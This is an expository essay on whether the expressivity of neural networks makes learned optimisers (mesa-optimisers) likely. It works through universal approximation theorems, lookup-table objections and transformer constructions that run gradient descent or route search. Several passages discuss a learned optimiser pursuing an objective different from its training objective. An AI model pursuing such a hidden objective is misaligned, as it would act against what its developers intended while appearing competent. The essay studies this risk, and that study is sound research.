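# Neural network expressivity and the odds of learning an optimiser

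## The claim and the steps it rests on

The expressivity of a neural network is the range of functions it can compute under some setting of its adjustable numbers. For large networks, this range is very wide. Some writers on AI safety conclude that such a network could come to contain an optimiser, a procedure that searches among options for one that scores well, even though nobody programmed one in. Others reply that being able to represent almost anything does not by itself make a model favour any one thing.

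### Networks, weights and training

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". It is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear rule. A common rule, the ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A forward pass is one run from input to output with the weights fixed. Engineers choose the architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers), and training then sets the weights.

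Training needs a score, usually a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same using a few examples at a time. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* applies gradient descent to a single number. It finds the square root of two by minimising the loss $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x^2=2$, starting from $x=1$. The slope there is $4x(x^2-2)=-4$, so with a step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004, and enough repetitions bring it to 1.41421. Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers at once in this way.

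Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a network's model class as all the functions that some setting of its weights can express, and learning as finding a good setting. The link between settings and functions has a name, which comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. If $\Theta$ is the set of weight settings and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of functions the model can express, the parameter-function map is

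$$\mathcal{M}: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta.$$

Gradient descent changes the parameters in $\Theta$, but the network's behaviour on new inputs depends only on which function in $\mathcal{F}$ those parameters compute. The map from $\Theta$ to $\mathcal{F}$ is many-to-one. For example, a network that computes $v\cdot\max(0, wx)$ gives the same outputs with $w=2$ and $v=3$ as with $w=1$ and $v=6$.

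Even small networks can have a very large $\mathcal{F}$. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output, which has about two thousand adjustable numbers. The inputs can take $2^7=128$ combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, more than $10^{38}$. The team checked that the network can express almost all of them.

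A learner with that much freedom also needs an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) makes the standard point that without this bias, a network would have no way to choose between them. One way to measure the bias before training is the prior $P(f)$, the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function $f$.

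### What counts as an optimiser

A function specifies only which output goes with each input. An algorithm is a series of steps for producing that output, and many algorithms can compute the same function. Suppose a program receives the map of a maze and must return a route to the exit. It might store a route for every maze it will be given and look up the answer, or it might explore the passages, back out of dead ends, and return the route that worked. If both versions return the same routes, they compute the same function, but only the second searches for a route.

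Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for the case where training produces a network that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective, and that explicitly represents that objective within itself. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a system is an optimiser. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably but optimises nothing, because the optimising happened earlier, when a person searched for a design that would work. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches weight settings for a low loss. When it produces a network that runs its own search, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training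 procedure the base optimiser and the network the mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

A looser definition looks at behaviour alone. In its weakest version, anything whose behaviour appears to serve some objective counts as an optimiser, even the bottle cap, whose objective would be to behave like a bottle cap. Flint's *The ground of optimization* gives a stricter definition, in which an optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. The square-root program qualifies, since it still arrives at 1.41421 if its estimate is overwritten halfway through. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a tree growing upwards also qualify, though neither compares candidates or contains a representation of a goal.

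How much expressivity can prove depends on the definition of an optimiser. On the loose reading, which requires only optimised-looking behaviour, the claim follows almost directly, because a network that can compute nearly any function can also show nearly any such behaviour. It does not follow on the strict reading, which requires internal search, because a stored table could produce the same behaviour. The strict reading is the one at issue here, although Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

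The answer matters for AI safety because a learned optimiser's objective may differ from the one engineers used in training. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may instead learn the objective of reaching red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would then navigate competently to the wrong place.

### The inference

Written out, the argument from expressivity to learned optimisers runs like this:

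1. The architecture can represent very many functions.
2. Some settings of its weights make the forward pass run an optimiser.
3. Training searches over weight settings for ones with a low loss.
4. So training could find a setting that runs an optimiser.
5. So training probably will find one.

The claim changes from "could" to "probably will" between steps 4 and 5, and nothing in the first four steps justifies the change. Let $A$ be the set of weight settings at which the network runs an optimiser. Step 2 is the claim that $A$ is not empty, step 4 that training has some chance of ending in $A$, and step 5 that this chance is better than even. These claims differ greatly in strength, and the size of $\mathcal{F}$ does not determine the probability in step 5.

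There is also an earlier gap, between step 1, which is about functions, and step 2, which is about algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a tabular model, which learns the output for each input independently and so will never be a mesa-optimiser. Over a finite set of inputs, such a table can represent every function, so it is as expressive as any model could be, yet its $A$ is empty. Step 2 therefore needs its own evidence, from actual weights that run a search. Rafael Harth's beginner's guide *Inner Alignment* now states the step as a condition: the problem exists insofar as some sets of weights implement specific search algorithms. Harth had earlier appealed to universal approximation but withdrew that argument. Some evidence for step 2 has since appeared in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), which presents what it describes as a concrete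 toy model in which mesa-optimisation occurs.

Even step 4 requires slightly more than a non-empty $A$. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a training algorithm may converge only on part of the model class, so a network's effective capacity can be smaller than its nominal capacity. Gradient descent will not find an optimiser that lies in a part of $\Theta$ it never reaches.

The 2019 paper claimed less of this than people sometimes think. Its broadest statement about expressivity is in a footnote that starts from TreeQN, a game-playing agent whose designers built a tree search into it. The footnote suggests that an agent with a sufficiently expressive network might learn a similar algorithm without having it built in, and then generalises: "optimization might in principle take place in any sufficiently expressive learned system". Because it is qualified by "might" and "in principle", this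 claim goes no further than step 4.

The main text goes further in a passage on model capacity. Hubinger and colleagues write that a larger capacity broadens the space of possible learned algorithms and makes it more likely that the base optimiser will be able to find a mesa-optimiser, "assuming the base optimizer is incentivized to do so". The claim depends mostly on that condition. If training gives no advantage to networks that search, a wider space of algorithms will contain more that search, but training will have no reason to settle on one. Hubinger and colleagues also define capacity as the range of *algorithms* that the base optimiser can find, which skips the gap between steps 1 and 2. They discuss what might supply the incentive separately, focusing mostly on varied tasks and pressure towards short descriptions, and are tentative there too. For realistic training methods, they write,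 "it is less clear to what extent mesa-optimizers will be selected for".

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, is less cautious and treats mesa-optimization as likely rather than just possible. It cites the 2019 paper for the statement that "three converging pressures render mesa-optimization likely in capable systems". The pressures are a bias in training towards compact algorithms, the variety of training environments, and tasks that call for planning. None of these is expressivity, so Pierucci and colleagues are not inferring "probably will" from "can represent". Their claim is about what training rewards, and it is weak because the 2019 paper offered the argument from varied environments as a hypothesis with a toy model, and warned that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

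### Flexibility without direction

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) give the clearest reply to arguments from expressivity alone, in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. They separate a model's support, the range of datasets to which it gives any probability, from its inductive biases, the way it spreads probability over that range. Probabilities must sum to one, so a model that can only draw straight lines puts a lot of probability on the few datasets it covers, while a very flexible model has to share the same total among far more. Its flexibility doesn't determine how it divides that total. In an illustration they label hypothetical, a large fully connected network spreads probability too evenly to be a good model of images, while a convolutional network, whose wiring suits pictures, is also flexible but concentrates probability on image-like problems.

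Their opening example makes the same point. A polynomial with terms up to $x^{10{,}000}$ can follow almost any series of airline passenger numbers, but knowing this is almost no help in forecasting next month's. The forecast depends on which coefficients the modeller treats as likely beforehand, and a sensible choice can make the polynomial favour quite simple curves. Later writing on large networks has kept this emphasis. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends combining a flexible hypothesis space with soft preferences between solutions. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), on language learning, holds that the hard limits of a network's hypothesis space matter less than the soft constraints inside it.

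The same reply applies to optimisers, since a larger network can represent more search algorithms but also more tables, rules of thumb and mixtures of these. The training data don't determine which one the network learns. For functions, *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that a network with more parameters than data has infinitely many weight settings that fit the training set exactly and disagree everywhere else. Which one training finds depends on the architecture, the training optimiser's implicit biases, the scale of the initial weights and when training stops. The problem is worse for algorithms, because the maze program that explores and the one that looks up its answers may agree on every possible input, in which case no amount of data could distinguish them. If training produces the explorer, something about the architecture or the training procedure must have favoured it.

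None of this makes learned optimisers improbable. A bias could favour search or disfavour it, and the reply from flexibility gives no reason to expect one over the other. Expressivity is still necessary for a learned optimiser, since a model that can only represent straight lines will never learn to search a maze, however long it is trained. But estimating the odds that a model will learn an optimiser requires other evidence.

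## What universal approximation theorems establish

The usual support for step 1, that a network's architecture can represent very many functions, is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another the same year. The theorem does support step 1, but its proof shows why it gives almost no support for step 2, the existence of weights that run an optimiser.

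### The theorem and its conditions

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2025), in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, state the classical result for a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. For a single output it runs as follows. Take any continuous function $g$ of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any error $\varepsilon>0$. Then there is a network $f$ with

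$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x\in[0,1]^d.$$

The target must be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. The inputs must stay inside a bounded region, but the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that rescaling and shifting extend the result to any closed and bounded set. The hidden layer must also be wide enough. The width is chosen after $g$ and $\varepsilon$ and depends on both, so no single width works for every function.

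The choice of nonlinear rule matters much less. Cybenko's version used units whose output rises from 0 to 1, and Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that almost any rule works as long as it is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a network with one hidden layer of squaring units, for example, can compute only a quadratic, however wide it is. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, extend the result to deep feedforward networks, including the attention operations in language models. Under some technical conditions, a family of such networks is universal exactly when it contains at least one rule that is more than a weighted sum plus a constant. They conclude that approximation power is a baseline and that architectures should be compared on other properties, such as inductive bias. Sutherland (2025) remarks in the lecture notes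 *Universal Approximation* that people don't claim decision trees can do anything, although they are just as universal.

### A staircase proof

For a function of one input, Sutherland gives a proof that needs only arithmetic. Suppose $g$ is $M$-Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than $M$ times the change in its input. The network uses threshold units, which output 1 once the input reaches a set value and 0 below it. Let $N=\lceil M/\varepsilon\rceil$, the ratio rounded up to a whole number, and place the thresholds at $b_i = i\varepsilon/M$ for $i=0,\dots,N-1$. They cut the interval into strips of width at most $\varepsilon/M$. The network is

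$$f(x)=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}a_i\,\mathbf 1(x\ge b_i),\qquad a_0=g(0),\quad a_i=g(b_i)-g(b_{i-1}),$$

where $\mathbf 1(x\ge b_i)$ is the output of unit $i$. Each weight $a_i$ is the amount by which the target has risen or fallen since the previous threshold.

Now take any input $x$, and let $b_k$ be the last threshold at or below it. Units 0 to $k$ are on and the rest are off. The weights of the active units add up to $g(b_k)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. So the network returns the target's value at the left edge of the strip that contains $x$, and

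$$|g(x)-f(x)|=|g(x)-g(b_k)|\le M\,|x-b_k|\le M\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{M}=\varepsilon.$$

For $g(x)=x^2$ the steepest slope on the interval is 2, so $M=2$. An error of at most 0.1 takes 20 units, with thresholds at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. At $x=0.73$ the first 15 units are on and the network outputs $0.70^2=0.49$. The true value is 0.5329, so the error is about 0.043. An error of at most 0.01 would take 200 units.

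With $d$ inputs the strips become boxes. Choose a side length $\delta$ small enough that $g$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$ within a box. Sutherland sketches a network whose early layers work out which box the input is in, and whose last layer returns a value stored for that box. The number of boxes is about $(1/\delta)^d$. With $\delta=0.05$:

| Inputs | Boxes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 |
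| 10 | about $10^{13}$ |
| 784 (a 28-by-28-pixel grey image) | about $10^{1020}$ |

Sutherland notes that any method that must cover every continuous function needs a network of exponential size, so a better proof would not remove this growth. The version with boxes is also weaker than the staircase, since it bounds only the average error over the domain, and it needs very large weights.

### Size, range and training

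A useful function does not necessarily need an enormous network. The count of boxes covers the worst case, and the theorem doesn't give the size needed for any particular function, which can be much smaller. Sutherland cites a result from circuit theory that if a program computes a yes-or-no function in $T$ steps, then a network of size at most roughly $T^2$ can compute it too. Kratsios and Brugiapaglia's team compare the square-root function with a typical Brownian path, the jagged curve of a random walk. The two are equally smooth by the usual measure, so classical theory gives about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ neurons for each, where $\varepsilon$ is the error. But the square root can be computed by a short recipe, and their own theorem reduces its count to about $\varepsilon^{-1}$. For an error of 0.01, that means 100 neurons instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

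The theorem gives no guarantee outside the bounded region. At $x=2$, every unit in the 20-unit network for $x^2$ is on, and the network outputs $0.95^2=0.9025$ instead of 4. At $x=-1$, every unit is off, and it outputs 0 instead of 1. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, emphasises this restriction on the grounds that natural systems have open and shifting domains. This is a fair point about the theorem, but it doesn't show that trained networks fail outside their training range. Some may do well there, for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

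The staircase gets its weights from the value of $g$ at every threshold, whereas gradient descent starts from random weights and sees only a finite set of examples. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) notes that approximation theorems do not establish how many neurons a given accuracy takes, whether gradient descent will find the right parameters, or whether the result will generalise. Finding the weights that best fit a dataset is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, and Sutherland notes that this holds even for a single ReLU unit with squared error. Gradient descent often does well in practice anyway, but approximation theorems do not explain why. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats approximation as one requirement among several, and calls an approximation theorem a statement about the existence of functions.

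### The lookup-table objection

The theorems do not specify how a network computes its function, which is their most important omission for learned optimisers. The network of boxes works much like a lookup table, in that it finds the right box and returns the stored value. If the target were a route planner's output, this network would closely match the planner's answers without comparing any routes.

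*Inner Alignment* originally argued that because neural networks are universal function approximators, some of them "will implement specific search algorithms". A reader objected that a large enough table can also approximate any function, and that choosing actions from a table involves no search or planning. Harth agreed and withdrew the argument. The proof he knew also worked by brute force, using very large networks, so it didn't seem to be evidence that weights implementing algorithms exist. He asked readers for other evidence.

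Cybenko's original proof uses general theorems of functional analysis to show that an approximating network exists, but it doesn't construct one. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) criticises approximation theory for treating functions simply as input–output maps and overlooking the computation behind them.

The reader also claimed, too strongly, that a feedforward network with frozen weights isn't importantly different from a lookup table. On this view, game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and MuZero search only because their designers attached a separate tree search, though the reader allowed that a network which feeds its output back into itself might be different. But a network with fixed weights can compute in stages, with each layer working on the results of the one before. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart prove that networks can copy a circuit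 one elementary operation at a time, and their examples include a shortest-path algorithm. The next section covers weights written by hand to run optimisers. The reader's objection therefore shows that the inference from the theorem fails, but not that networks are lookup tables.

### One maze, two algorithms

We can work through the earlier maze program, which could either look up its route or explore, in full for a small grid. The maze is a three-by-three grid with cells numbered 1 to 9 row by row, the entrance at cell 1 and the exit at cell 9. The grid has twelve pairs of neighbouring cells, and each pair has either a wall or a gap between them, so twelve yes-or-no values describe a maze and there are $2^{12}=4{,}096$ possible mazes. The function to compute maps each maze to its shortest route, or to "none" if there isn't one, with a fixed rule for choosing between equally short routes.

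Suppose that walls separate cells 2 and 5, 5 and 6, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8, and that all the other pairs have gaps. A table program with 4,096 rows finds the row that matches these twelve values and returns the route stored there, 1–4–5–8–9. A breadth-first search instead explores all paths in parallel. It starts at cell 1 and marks the cells one step away, 2 and 4. Next it marks 3, 5 and 7, then 6 and 8, then 9. It then traces back from 9 through 8, 5 and 4 to 1, and returns the same route. Unlike the table program, the search also follows 2, 3 and 6 into a dead end.

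The two programs agree on all 4,096 mazes, so a theorem that measures only the gap between outputs can't distinguish them. What does separate them is how they grow. A five-by-five grid has 40 pairs of neighbours, so the table needs about $10^{12}$ rows, while the search still visits at most 25 cells. (This matters if training favours short descriptions, which a later section takes up.)

Kratsios and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, work out the same contrast for networks that find the shortest distances between all pairs of $k$ places, given the lengths of the roads between them. If a designer knows only that the answer varies smoothly with the road lengths, the standard construction needs a network of size around $\varepsilon^{-ck^2}$, for some constant $c$. The designer can instead copy the textbook algorithm, which repeatedly checks whether a detour through another place shortens a route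 and keeps the shorter one. For a fixed number of places, the size then grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. One more decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the first size by $10^{ck^2}$ and adds a constant to the second. The existence of the compact network follows from the algorithm, not from the universal approximation theorem. The result also covers only the number of parameters in a constructed network, not training.

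Not every program is as easy to classify as these two. Another reader asked Harth what separates "running a search" from "applying a bunch of rules", given that breadth-first search is itself a list of rules, and a cat classifier's rules might look like a search over some space if described in the right way. Harth replied that he didn't know of a simple way to draw the line, and suggested that there might be a spectrum. The lookup-table objection still holds, because one clear case of a function computed without search is enough to support it. The vague boundary is a bigger problem when deciding whether a particular trained network contains an optimiser.

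### Choosing between near-equal options

A further difficulty is that the theorem requires a continuous target, and a function that returns the best option can be discontinuous. This doesn't matter in the nine-cell maze, where every input is a yes or a no and so can't change by a small amount. But suppose the corridors have lengths, and two routes of lengths $a$ and $b$ lead to the exit. The output is 0 for the first route and 1 for the second. The second route is shorter when $t=a-b$ is positive, so the correct output jumps from 0 to 1 as $t$ passes zero.

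The failure is real, and not just a gap in the proof. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its output has to pass through the values between 0 and 1. Somewhere near the tie it is wrong by at least about a half, and extra width doesn't help. What a network can do is confine the error to a narrow band. Sutherland uses a ramp that is 0 up to $t=0$, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from $t=\sigma$ onwards. Two ReLU units produce it:

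$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\bigl(\max(0,t)-\max(0,t-\sigma)\bigr).$$

With $\sigma=0.01$, a difference of $t=0.004$ gives an output of 0.4, which corresponds to neither route. If $t$ is uniformly distributed between $-1$ and 1, such intermediate outputs occur on 0.5 per cent of inputs. A narrower band makes them rarer but requires larger weights, because the slope is $1/\sigma$.

A ReLU network can compute the length of the best route exactly, even at ties, because that length equals $a-\max(0,a-b)$. Only the choice of route is discontinuous. An engineer can recover a sharp choice by rounding the network's output to the nearest option, but then the jump happens outside the network. Continuity therefore prevents a network from perfectly copying an optimiser's choices near ties, but the network can still approximate the rest of the optimiser's behaviour.

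### Smooth functions as solutions to optimisation problems

So far the question has been whether networks can match the outputs of optimisers. Jin, Khattar and colleagues (2022), in *On Solution Functions of Optimization*, asked the converse, namely which functions an optimisation problem can match. A solution function takes some data $x$ and returns the best choice of $z$ for those data,

$$\pi(x)=\arg\min_{z\in R(x)} g(z;x),$$

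where $g$ is here the score to minimise and $R(x)$ the set of permitted choices. They assume that the best choice is unique, which sets ties aside.

With no restriction on the score or the constraints, an optimisation problem can trivially represent any function $\mu$ by asking for the $z$ closest to $\mu(x)$, which is $\mu(x)$ itself. Jin and colleagues dismiss this construction as uninteresting and turn to linear programs, in which the score and the constraints are all linear in $z$. These are universal too. For any target with $n$ inputs and continuous second derivatives, and any error $\varepsilon$, some linear program with $n+1$ variables has a solution function within $\varepsilon$ of the target everywhere on $[0,1]^n$. The number of constraints is on the order of $(n/\varepsilon)^{n/2}$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes about 200 constraints for two inputs and $10^{15}$ for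 ten, so the number again grows exponentially with dimension.

One of their constructions multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1 by solving two optimisation problems in a row. To multiply 0.5 by 0.4, it first finds the largest $z$ with $0.5z\le 1$, which is 2. It then finds the largest $z$ with $2z\le 0.4$, which is 0.2, the product. A pocket calculator also returns 0.2, but people wouldn't call it an optimiser for that reason.

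This is a problem for any purely behavioural definition of an optimiser. Suppose a network counts as an optimiser whenever its outputs match the solutions of some optimisation problem. By the theorem, every smooth function on a bounded domain meets that definition to any desired accuracy. The definition therefore excludes almost nothing, and we learn nothing about a trained network by finding that it qualifies. Likewise, finding a linear program that reproduces a network's behaviour is not, by itself, evidence that the network searches.

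A behavioural definition can be tightened by restricting which problems count. For example, it could require a single short objective that explains behaviour across many situations. The constructions above don't supply one. In the trivial case the score contains the target function, and the linear programs need a great many constraints to describe that function. A definition could also adopt Flint's requirement that the system recover from disturbances. Both requirements demand more than outputs that match the solutions of some problem, and neither follows from universal approximation.

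### One network for every function

The 2025 theorem of Bournez and colleagues comes closer to a claim about algorithms. In the classical theorem, each function needs its own network. Bournez and colleagues construct a single recurrent ReLU network, at most 12 units wide, that uses the same weights for every function. The network takes its own output as its next input. Its initial input consists of the point $x$, an encoding of the function $f$, and the desired precision $\varepsilon$. After some number $T$ of repetitions, its output is within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$, and the same $T$ works for every $x$ in the domain.

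The network in the proof converts $x$ into a string of digits, simulates a universal Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program given to it as data), and converts the result back into a number. Researchers already knew in the 1990s how to simulate a Turing machine with a recurrent network, so the hard part was converting $x$ into digits. The first binary digit is 1 for a number just above one half and 0 for a number just below it, and no ReLU network can reproduce this jump.

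Storing the digits in base 4, with 1 for a binary 0 and 3 for a binary 1, avoids this problem. A stored number whose first digit is 1 lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 0.75 and 1. No stored number falls between 0.5 and 0.75, so a continuous function can rise from 0 to 1 in that gap. Converting an arbitrary $x$ into this code still fails for some values, so the network runs a second copy of the computation on a slightly shifted input. At least one of the two copies is always right, and an error signal suppresses whichever one goes wrong.

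This construction differs from a lookup table in two ways. First, the network carries out a computation step by step, and the encoding of $f$ can be read as the description of a circuit that computes it, so if the encoding describes a search, the network runs that search. Second, the network's running time depends on how long the target takes to compute, whereas the size of the staircase depended on how steep the target was. If a program can approximate the function in time $t$, the number of repetitions is polynomial in $t$ and in the number of binary digits of precision.

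Even so, the input must already contain the search. Someone has to write the description of $f$ and give it to the network, and nothing in the theorem suggests that training would supply one. Bournez and colleagues say they do not offer practical tools for training very deep networks or language models. The encoding of an arbitrary continuous function may need infinitely many digits, which the network has to process exactly. The theorem also gives no upper bound on $T$ that holds for all functions, whereas a single forward pass through an ordinary network has a fixed number of layers.

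## Networks built to run an optimiser, and the limits of depth and memory

Step 2 of the inference needs weights that run an optimiser, and the most direct way to show that they exist is to write some down. Researchers have done this for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the full definition. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. Every layer updates all the vectors in two stages. The first stage, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer's weights turn each vector into a query, a key and a value, and the match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the second token's value the first receives. In the second stage, a small ordinary neural network processes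 each token separately. Both stages add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers put there.

### Gradient descent in one attention layer

The simplest construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, who chose weights that make a single attention layer take one step of gradient descent. The input contains $N$ examples, each a pair $(x_i,y_i)$, and then a new $x$ whose $y$ the network has to predict. The model to fit is $y=Wx$. Ordinary gradient descent would lower the loss

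$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)^2$$

by changing $W$ with a step of size $\eta$:

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

Suppose the examples are $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, $W$ starts at 0, and $\eta=0.4$. The errors $Wx_i-y_i$ are $-2$ and $-4$, so the gradient is $\tfrac12(-2\cdot1-4\cdot2)=-5$, and $W$ moves from 0 to $0.4\cdot5=2$. The updated model predicts 6 for $x=3$.

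The attention layer gets the same answer without ever storing $W$. Each example occupies one token, $(x_i,y_i)$, and the new input occupies a test token, $(x,0)$. Standard attention passes the match scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues leave the softmax out, so each score is simply key times query. They choose weights that make the query and the key of a token equal to its $x$, and its value equal to $-y$, and they multiply the total by $\eta/N$. The second entry of the test token then changes by

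$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\,x).$$

Apart from the minus sign, this is $\Delta W\,x$ for a step that starts at $W=0$, and a final weight of $-1$ reverses the sign. In the worked example, the test token $(3,0)$ has a score of $1\cdot3=3$ with the first example and $2\cdot3=6$ with the second. The values are $-2$ and $-4$, so the total is $3\cdot(-2)+6\cdot(-4)=-30$. Multiplying by $0.4/2$ gives $-6$, which the final weight turns into an output of 6.

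The layer updates the example tokens by the same rule. Here they become $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, where the second entry is now the part of $y$ that the model has not yet explained. With a smaller step there would be something left over, and a second layer with the same weights could work on it. For $\eta=0.2$:

| Layers | Example tokens | Implied $W$ | Prediction for $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 0 | 0 |
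| 1 | (1, 1), (2, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5), (2, 1) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0.25), (2, 0.5) | 1.75 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the remaining error, so $K$ layers take $K$ steps. (The sums have to run over the examples only, so the test token provides a query but no key or value.)

A single layer arguably does nothing worth calling optimisation. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that one step from $W=0$ is equivalent to kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that adds up known answers weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one. They argue that this description is too limited because it covers only one layer. In the table above, every layer corrects the errors left by the previous one, so the network improves a candidate step by step. It is less clear that the network represents its objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues require. The weights are arranged to reduce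 squared error, but the network never computes the loss.

Even so, step 2 holds for this simplified transformer, at least for a small optimiser with a narrow objective. Much of the simplification can also be relaxed. If the input lists each $x$ and $y$ as separate tokens, an earlier attention layer can copy them into one token. An ordinary network stage before the attention can transform the inputs so that gradient descent fits curves as well as straight lines. Softmax is harder to add back. Von Oswald and colleagues could not get one softmax attention operation to match gradient descent, although two side by side came much closer because one cancels most of the distortion in the other. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on linear regression data, the best possible weights for one layer of softmax-free attention implement exactly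 one gradient step. A later section discusses whether trained transformers use such weights.

An older theorem sounds stronger than the attention layer result but is weaker evidence for step 2. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2018) shows that a deep enough network, after one gradient step on the examples, can approximate "any learning algorithm". However, the paper defines a learning algorithm as a function from a dataset and a test input to a prediction, regardless of how that function is computed. In the proof, the network identifies which combination of training and test input it has received and returns the output assigned to that combination. This is the lookup table again, whereas the attention layer's weights specify the procedure. Finn and Levine call their proof "simple though inefficient".

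### Finding a route

A transformer can also be built to search a graph. Each cell of the nine-cell maze gets its own token, which holds the set of cells found to be reachable from it. The obvious method extends every set by one step per layer. The route 1–4–5–8–9 has four steps, so the set for cell 1 first includes cell 9 after four layers. With this method, $L$ layers find the cells up to $L$ steps away.

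Joining known routes is much faster. The first layer joins 1–4 to 4–5 and 5–8 to 8–9, giving routes from cell 1 to cell 5 and from cell 5 to cell 9. The second layer joins these into a route from 1 to 9. Route length doubles with each layer, so $L$ layers can cover $2^L$ steps, and ten layers can cover 1,024. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) describes a version in which each token holds a set of reachable nodes, copies the set held by a token at the edge of its own set, and merges the two. Attention can join three routes at once, since it multiplies a query, a key and a value. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can handle graphs in which the shortest route between any two connected nodes has at most $3^L$ steps.

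Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, work out the doubling scheme in detail. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if the graph has a route of at most $2^\ell$ steps from $i$ to $j$. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j)\iff \text{there is a } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k)\text{ and }B_\ell(k,j).$$

For a graph with $n$ points, the transformer needs 18 layers of overhead and two more for each of $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ rounds. A 32-layer transformer can therefore handle 128 points, and an 80-layer one about 2.1 billion, a limit that Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded. Depth is not a practical constraint, but the construction also needs $n^3$ padding tokens, which are blank tokens in the input that serve as working space. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion points.

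So far the scheme determines only whether a route exists. To find the shortest one, the network can store distances instead of yes-or-no answers and keep the smallest sum over all midpoints $k$. This makes it an optimiser, because it compares candidates by a score and selects the best. A large maze can have a huge number of routes, but the network doesn't list them, because it reuses each partial result in every longer route that contains it.

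### What a fixed number of layers rules out

In both constructions, larger problems need more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that some such growth is unavoidable. They compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that process bits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. With a threshold of three, for example, the inputs 110011 give 1 because four of them are 1. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when the depth stays constant as the input length $n$ grows and the number of gates grows only polynomially, like $n^2$ or $n^3$. Merrill and Sabharwal also require uniformity, meaning that one program, using little memory, can write out the circuit for any input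 length.

Their theorem covers transformers with a fixed number of layers whose internal numbers have $O(\log n)$ bits of precision for $n$ tokens. For a million tokens, this is some constant multiple of 20 bits. Every problem that such a transformer solves is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, because transformers process all tokens in parallel. Each layer multiplies short numbers and adds up many of them, which threshold circuits can do at constant depth. A fixed number of layers multiplies that depth by a constant.

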